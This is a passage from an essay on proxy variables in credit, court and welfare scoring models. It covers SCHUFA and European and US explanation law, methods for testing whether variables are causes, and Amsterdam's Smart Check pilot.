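SCHUFA also promises that consumers see the same score as companies. According to Hesse, the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported in September 2026 that SCHUFA runs other models alongside the public one, including a separate score for mortgages. Rhein-Zeitung's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (2026) notes that companies can get additional credit data on request. IT Finanzmagazin's *Transparenzoffensive in Gefahr* (2026) argues that these special scores undermine the agency's promise of transparency. SCHUFA rejected the accusation.

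The promise may be accurate for the public score and still mislead. If a bank used the mortgage score to turn Jana down for a mortgage, the twelve-line table would accurately explain a score that the bank had not used. She might conclude that she had to stay in her new flat for years, when the bank had refused her for another reason. An explanation therefore has to be accurate about the decision as well as about a model.

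### What European law requires

The GDPR restricts automated decisions about people and gives them a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In December 2023, in a case also involving SCHUFA, the EU Court of Justice ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a company relies heavily on the score in deciding whether to offer a contract.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, the court explained what the information must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check had rated her a poor risk. The court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. She had to be able to understand the explanation, so neither a formula alone nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The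 court suggested that an agency could tell people how far different data would have changed the result. If the agency claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the agency's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

This is a duty to give a faithful explanation. The words "actually applied" rule out a plausible explanation that does not match the calculation, but the judgment does not require the agency to show why a factor is associated with unpaid bills. Telling Jana that she would have scored 63 points higher if she had not moved would be the kind of answer the court had in mind.

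The judgment can arguably be read more broadly. The court linked the right to information to the GDPR right to contest an automated decision and express a point of view. Jana can contest a wrong moving date using the points table alone, but to argue that her move does not make her a worse risk, she would need to know what moves usually indicate. The court did not require agencies to explain that, however, and an agency that explained its calculation clearly would probably have met its duty.

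German courts used to require much less. In 2014, the Federal Court of Justice treated the score formula, the weights and the comparison groups as trade secrets that outweighed the customer's interest in transparency (Blasek, 2025). The statute on scoring required data to be relevant to the calculation under a recognised statistical method. A proxy can meet that requirement as easily as a cause, because the test is whether a variable predicts.

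The same court ruled again on 21 October 2026, in four cases about information that SCHUFA had given people in 2023. *SCHUFA-Auskunft* (Schebitz, 2026) reports that these people had received their scores, the rating levels, the estimated probabilities of payment, and the types of data used, with the default risk for each, but wanted to know how the calculation worked. A higher court in Dresden had ordered SCHUFA to tell them more, but the Federal Court of Justice set those judgments aside in part and sent the cases back.

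The court held that customers have a right to a fuller explanation only if the score was decisive for something with serious consequences, such as the refusal of a contract. Nicolas (2026), in *SCHUFA-Urteil*, reports that customers have to prove this, but that the court made it fairly easy. If SCHUFA sent a company the score and a refusal followed soon afterwards, courts will presume that the score was the reason. For customers who have this right, the 2023 letters were not enough. The court left open how much detail SCHUFA must give.

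The lawyer Beata Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, welcomes the presumption because banks and SCHUFA had long referred rejected customers to each other. But she objects that people can now see how a score was calculated only after it has harmed them. This matters less for the public score, since SCHUFA publishes the points anyway, but it could matter a good deal for the special scores, which a customer may not know about until a bank refuses a loan.

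The new Section 37a of Germany's data protection act took effect on 20 November 2026. SCHUFA must now disclose what influences its score most, according to Schaaf's *Schufa* (2026). This disclosure again describes how the score is calculated. vzbv also expects the section to strengthen the rules on which data are suitable, but asks how lawmakers will prevent characteristics unrelated to payment from unfairly disadvantaging people.

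Article 86 of the EU AI Act will add a right to an explanation from the company that takes the decision, such as the bank. It covers decisions based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including credit scoring, if they significantly affect someone who considers the effect harmful. The bank will have to give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR right, this right does not depend on the decision being fully automated. It applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right.

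Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the National Law Review reported in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring. Article 86 is in a different chapter from most of those duties, so a court might read the dates differently, but customers probably cannot rely on it before December 2027. It is also unclear whether a simple points table counts as an AI system. The Act does not cover rules written only by people, but it might cover points that a program derived from data.

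Article 86 requires a faithful account of how the system contributed to the decision. The phrase "main elements of the decision" could include the bank's reasons for trusting the score, and a court might decide that an explanation without them is not meaningful. The text does not require the bank to know why people who have moved recently default more often.

### American rules on refusing credit

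In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant specific reasons or tell them that they can ask for the reasons. The lender must name the principal reasons, and it is not enough to say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. The official commentary advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

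The commentary suggests two ways to find the reasons in a points table. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who just passed, or below the average of all applicants. For Jana's table, either method could pick time at current address, depending on how long other applicants had lived at theirs. The two methods can also give different reasons for the same refusal, and both would be faithful.

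The commentary states that a creditor "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant". For example, it allows a notice to give "length of residence" as the reason without adding that the period was too short. It also says that a lender that uses a scoring system must disclose the factors that actually counted, even if the applicant cannot see how a factor, such as the age of a car, relates to creditworthiness.

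American law thus requires lenders to give their actual reasons, but expressly does not require those reasons to be justified. Jana would learn less from such a notice than from SCHUFA's table, since two or three words would not even tell her which way the factor worked. The rule does at least let applicants find out when a lender has used an odd factor, because the lender cannot replace it with a more sensible-sounding one.

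### Whether the law should ask for more

The best argument for a duty to justify is that people cannot otherwise challenge a proxy. If SCHUFA had to say that recent movers default more often mainly because many have lost their jobs or separated, Jana could reply with her new contract, and a credit officer could check the fact that matters. vzbv similarly calls for hardship procedures that consider individual circumstances.

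Such a duty might also make agencies investigate their own criteria. Nobody required the Dutch student finance officials to find out what else distance correlated with, but an agency that had to defend each criterion would at least have to consider this.

Lenders can reply that they need only a forecast, like a judge choosing only between release and jail. SCHUFA may also not know the cause, because it has records of addresses and payments but not of divorces. Banning every criterion without a proven causal role could remove much of the score, and less accurate scores would lead banks to refuse some reliable customers or charge everybody more.

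The more serious objection is that a legal duty to supply causes would encourage agencies to invent them. The experiment by Myint et al. suggests that some readers would believe a confident statement that movers are unreliable. Such a statement would be worse than "statistics show", because an agency that writes "statistics show" is at least not pretending to know the cause.

A more limited duty would avoid most of this. SCHUFA could publish the default rates behind each step of the address criterion and state whether it has any evidence of a cause. Customers would then know that their move counts against them only because other people who moved defaulted more often. A bank could still use the criterion, but it would find it harder to refuse to look at Jana's payslip.

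## How to find a proxy, and what replacing it costs

People can at least see the proxies in an interpretable model. Rudin argues that this makes potential bias much easier to detect and debate than in a black box. In the project on New York's power grid, the records included repair tickets typed by dispatchers and cable accounts from the nineteenth century. The team used logistic regression models, which the power engineers could discuss, and the engineers' comments helped the team correct the data. Reading the models also exposed false assumptions about how the data had been created. These rounds of correction produced the most accurate models.

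This works when the reader knows the field and the variable looks odd, as asthma did to the pneumonia researchers, but it fails when the variable looks reasonable. DUO's criteria were public for more than a decade, and distance from the parents' home still seemed a sensible thing to check. An agency therefore has to test the variables that look reasonable as well as the odd ones.

### Measuring the suspected cause better

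In the city with the courthouse beside the motorway, people miss hearings because they lack transport, but the program chose the district because 30% of the answers about transport were wrong. Suppose the court suspects this and has staff phone defendants the day before the hearing to correct their answers. It can then compare how often outer and inner residents who give the same answer miss hearings, and see whether the difference shrinks as the answers become more accurate.

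| Wrong answers about transport | Difference in missed hearings between districts, same answer |
|---|---|
| 30% | 16.0 points |
| 20% | 13.2 points |
| 10% | 8.4 points |
| 5% | 4.8 points |
| None | 0 |

Even with 5% of answers wrong, the district seems to make a difference of almost five points, so the trend is more informative than any single figure. If the difference had stayed at 16 points, the court should have looked for another cause, such as on-call work.

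The address may have an effect even if the difference shrinks. If the outer district had no buses, living there would leave people without transport, and moving house would help, but better answers would still shrink the difference in the same way. To tell the two cases apart, the court would have to find out whether people lost their transport before or after they moved there.

### Testing the rule in other places and periods

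A developer with records from several courts can train the model on all but one of them, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for each court. *Stage-driven mortality and clinical risk stratification among lung cancer patients in Dhaka* describes this procedure with four hospitals and a readable logistic regression. The researchers first removed the hospital's name from the prediction model, because a model cannot learn anything about a hospital that is missing from its training data. A court would have the same problem with district names, and would have to replace them with something other cities also have, such as average rent or distance from the centre.

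If the rule predicts badly in another city, its success probably depended on local circumstances. But a proxy can easily pass this test. Poorer people live where rents are low in most cities, so a rule based on cheap districts might work in all of them. A real cause, such as lack of transport, can also fail the test if the other city holds its hearings by video.

Comparing places can also fail when there are too few of them. *From Training to Deployment* (2026) tests a method that uses differences between places to separate causes from variables that are merely correlated with the outcome. On simulated data from two places, the method gave every variable a score of zero. With three or more places and large enough differences between them, it ranked causes and non-causes perfectly in all 30 runs. However, when the second and third places differed from the first by equal amounts in opposite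 directions, it did little better than chance. When those differences were made larger, it did worse than chance, putting only 32% of pairs of a cause and a non-cause in the right order.

### Searching for a good model without the proxy

Programs that list the Rashomon set, the set of nearly optimal trees, can show whether any of those trees leaves out the suspected proxy. The answer depends on how far from optimal the developer allows a tree to be.

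In the court's case, the questionnaire rule produces 630 weighted errors, 10.5% more than the district rule's 570. With a margin of 5%, every good tree uses the district. With a margin of 11%, the court would also find the tree that uses only the questionnaire, and could decide whether avoiding addresses is worth 60 more weighted errors.

Rudin also uses many good models to look for causes. Rudin's lab repeats the search on many random resamplings of the data to get a range for each variable's importance instead of a single number. To estimate a variable's effect on one person, Rudin prefers to match that person with people who are almost identical except for that variable, and considers such methods fairly reliable.

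These checks are limited by the quality of the records, though. In the motorway city, matching would pair outer and inner residents who gave the same answer about transport, and would attribute a 16-point difference to the address. Finding a good tree without the district also doesn't show that the remaining variables are causes, because another proxy may have replaced it.

### Drawing the causes first

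Zapata Gonzalez's method starts from a causal diagram and lets the model use only direct causes, which kept staff numbers out of the factory's energy model. The court's diagram would have one arrow from rent to district and another from transport to missed hearings. District would not be a direct cause of missed hearings, so the model would not use it.

A mistake in the diagram can also carry over into the model. If court staff wrongly assume that long bus journeys make people from some districts miss hearings, and draw an arrow from the district to missed hearings, the method will keep the district in the model as a cause.

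Programs that infer cause and effect from data are not yet a dependable substitute for knowing the field. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested three of them on real datasets. One returned at least one cause in 4 of 14 tasks, another in 1 of 14 and the third in 1 of 6. In one task, a program returned the number of weeks someone had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, although it is more plausibly a result.

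### Changing the suspected cause in a trial

The most direct check is to change the suspected cause and see whether the outcome changes. Suppose the court offers a free taxi to a random half of 400 defendants. If everyone who needs the taxi takes it, about 20 of the 200 offered one will miss their hearing, compared with about 50 of the other 200.

The court can also compare the districts within the taxi group. If transport was the only reason they differed, outer and inner residents should now miss hearings equally often. If on-call work and childcare also mattered, as in the example with three causes, 12 points of the original 18-point gap would remain. With only about 100 people from each district in the taxi group, chance could easily produce a gap of several points, so the court would need a larger trial to be sure.

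A trial can change more than its designers intend. If staff phone people to arrange a taxi to their hearing, the call also reminds them of the hearing, so staff should phone the group that gets no taxi too. The result may not hold in another city or after a few years. Some trials would be wrong to run, such as one that randomly sends some people with severe pneumonia home.

### Why deleting the location often fails

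If a court suspects the district is a proxy, deletes it and trains the model again, another proxy can take its place. Suppose the records also show which of two offices each defendant registered at, and 90% of people used the one for their own district. The office has no effect on attendance, but people who registered at the outer office miss 32.2% of hearings and the others miss 17.8%. That gap of 14.4 points is larger than the questionnaire's gap of 12, so without the district, the tree-building program would choose the office.

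The new rule would flag 50 inner residents and 450 of the 500 outer residents. It would also be harder to question, because fewer people would recognise a registration office as a sign of where someone lives.

In *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning*, Bearth, Lechner and colleagues (2025) studied this problem using Swiss records on 64,262 unemployed people. They built short trees that assigned people to the programmes expected to give them the most months of work, then measured how strongly the assignments depended on gender and nationality. They used Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association).

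| Rule for assigning programmes | Association with gender and nationality | Average months in work, out of 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Tree may use gender and nationality | 0.459 | 17.909 |
| Same tree without them | 0.266 | 17.882 |
| Remaining variables adjusted as well | 0.087 | 17.884 |
| Everyone gets a computer course | 0 | 17.873 |

Deleting the two characteristics removed less than half of the association, because age, past earnings and having a degree still differed between the groups. The adjustment in the third row compares each person with others of the same gender and nationality. For example, a woman's earnings count as high if they are high among women of her nationality.

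This reduced the association much further, with a loss of less than a day of work per person. But the tree now needs a separate cut-off for each group, so whoever applies it has to know the person's gender and nationality. It also assigns some people who fall exactly on a cut-off at random. An official might find either feature hard to defend, even though the result is more equal.

The loss may be larger for other decisions. Here, giving everyone the same computer course did almost as well as the best tree, so treating people differently gained only about a day of work in the first place. The adjustment also weakens the link between the variables and the groups but doesn't turn any variable into a cause.

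### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried unusually hard to keep proxies out of Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. The city hoped to investigate fewer people while finding a larger share of faulty applications. Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, an additive model like the one Caruana and colleagues used for pneumonia. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city trained it on 3,400 past investigations.

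The model used 15 variables, including assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided postcodes because these can stand in for ethnic origin. They also consulted a council of welfare recipients and advocates, who persuaded them to use fewer variables but eventually called for the project to end.

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* shows that the model wrongly flagged 17.7% of people without Dutch citizenship and 13.7% of Dutch citizens in a first test, which had no consequences for applicants. It wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. The caseworkers' own errors, by contrast, more often affected women and Dutch nationals.

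The city then reweighted the training data. Among applications that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to those from Western applicants and less to those from non-Western applicants. Among the rest, it did the opposite. In tests, this almost removed the difference between the two groups.

From June to August 2023, the city used the model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others. It led to more investigations and was hardly any better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved one. The city ended the pilot that November and went back to relying on caseworkers. It had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

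Lighthouse Reports considers the decline hard to attribute. Part of it probably came from a cut-off that was too low. More than half of the training cases were labelled as having deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The low cut-off could explain the extra investigations, but not why the bias changed direction. With so few applications, some of the change may also have been due to chance.

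The first test is the better evidence about proxies. There was still a large difference by nationality even though the model did not use nationality or postcodes. The remaining variables may have carried the same information, or the old investigations may have treated some groups more harshly, which would have biased the training labels. The published figures are not enough to tell these explanations apart. In either case, someone reading the 15 variables could not have predicted how large the difference would be or that it would reverse.

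### When models with proxies predict better

Many researchers have hoped that models based on causes would work better in new places, because causes should change less than correlations. Nastl and Hardt tested this on 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each task, they used existing research to identify the variables that almost certainly affect the outcome, and a wider set that might. For diabetes, the first set included education and former smoking. The wider set added variables such as obesity, which can contribute to diabetes but can also result from its treatment.

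They then trained models on some groups or places and tested them on others. In all 16 tasks, models using every variable were the most accurate in both familiar and new settings, within the margins of error. Models using only causes lost no less accuracy in new settings, and in 7 tasks they did little more than predict the most common outcome for everyone. In all 5 tasks that included consequences of the outcome, adding those variables to the causes improved predictions in new settings.

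This is strong evidence against deleting every variable except the known causes. Nastl and Hardt acknowledge that they may have misclassified some variables, though their results held up when they moved single variables between the sets. They also acknowledge that the strict sets were very small. The one for predicting deaths in hospital had 5 of 7,491 variables. They conclude that the theory may be sound but that its assumptions rarely hold in data of this kind. Causes can also work differently from place to place. Smaller classes, for instance, improved teaching in Tennessee but did much less in California.

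Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, offer an explanation. Real datasets often lack a confounder, and its distribution differs between places. A variable with no effect of its own can then improve predictions by carrying information about the missing factor. The later presentation *When Shifts Happen* gives average accuracies for a program that combines many trees:

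| Variables | Familiar settings | New settings |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain causes | 81.2% | 69.9% |
| Possible causes as well | 84.8% | 76.7% |
| All variables | 85.2% | 77.0% |

Almost all the improvement came from adding possible causes. The other variables added only 0.3 points in new settings, and for a neural network they lowered accuracy from 73.8% to 73.3%. These figures therefore support keeping uncertain causes much more than keeping obvious proxies.

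Other recent work finds some advantage in causal knowledge. *CAFE* (2026) presents a program that builds new variables from recorded ones, using an approximate causal diagram as a guide rather than a strict filter. When the researchers artificially changed the data, the program lost about a quarter to a third as much accuracy as the best correlation-based methods. On American survey data, it kept 91.4% to 95.2% of its performance when moved from California to Texas or Ohio, or from 2014 to 2018.

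How much the places differ seems to matter a good deal. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) considers a developer with many records from one place and a few from another. It proves, for linear models, that causal knowledge can help when the places differ greatly, because the candidate models then differ enough in accuracy for a few local records to show which is better. When the candidates are too similar, no method can reliably pick the better one. In Nastl and Hardt's own simulations, too, causes predicted best only when the change was large.

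These findings don't justify treating a proxy as an explanation, because the studies measured how well models predict outcomes in places that already differ, not what happens when someone changes a variable. If Reddy and colleagues are right, a proxy that improves predictions may mean that the records lack an important cause. In that case, it makes more sense to look for the missing cause than to tell a defendant that her address is the problem.

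### What causal models cost in accuracy

When the causal diagram is correct, leaving out proxies can increase a model's error very little. Zapata Gonzalez compared models on four benchmark datasets with known causes. For additive models, the typical error rose from 24.3% to 25.0% when the models were limited to direct causes, and for most other methods the change was also below one percentage point. Linear regression's error rose more, from 29.8% to 35.1%.

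On questions about interventions, the causal models' errors were smaller by at least six points, but still large. The additive model's error was 105% with causes only and 112% with all variables, so even the better version's error was about as large as the quantities it was estimating. The causal models also had the true diagram in these comparisons.

The figures from Reddy and colleagues are probably closer to what an agency would face. Keeping only the almost certain causes lowered accuracy by 4 points in familiar settings and 7 in new ones. These figures differ from the benchmark results because the benchmark datasets recorded the relevant causes, while the real ones often did not.

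Whether the court loses accuracy by replacing district with transport depends on how well it measures transport. With the original questionnaire, the transport rule does worse than the district rule. If phone calls cut the wrong answers to 10%, the transport rule makes 510 weighted errors, compared with the district rule's 570. The court then has to pay for the calls, but it doesn't lose accuracy. The transport rule also avoids the district rule's failure when a new bus route or shuttle changes who has transport.

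### What to publish beside each variable

People outside the agency cannot judge a model's variables from a list alone. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the official Dutch entry for Smart Check, lists "information about home address" and "information on housing situation" without explaining why either should indicate a faulty application. The city last changed the entry in September 2025, and it still lists better judgement than staff as one of the model's advantages, although the pilot found no such improvement.

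A more useful entry would cover each variable separately. If the court kept its district rule after carrying out the checks above, it could publish this:

| Item | Entry for "lives in the outer district" |
|---|---|
| Effect on the result | Flags the defendant as likely to miss the hearing |
| Source | Address in the court's records |
| Cause, proxy or unknown | Proxy: moving house would not change attendance |
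| Probable reason for the link | More outer residents lack transport |
| Evidence for that reason | The gap between districts shrank with better transport data and closed in the taxi trial |
| Result without the variable | 630 weighted errors with the original questionnaire, against 570 |
| People it misjudges most | Outer residents with transport and inner residents without it |
| Groups it affects more | Rates of flagging and of false alarms by sex, age and origin |
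| Last test and next test | Dates, places and number of cases |
| Changes that would make it unreliable | A shuttle, a new bus route or a move of the courthouse |
| Evidence a defendant can offer | A working car or a dependable lift |

Most agencies could not fill in every row at first, and they should be allowed to answer "unknown" about causes. The last row would be most helpful to the outer resident with a reliable car, as long as court staff can change her result when she shows them the car.
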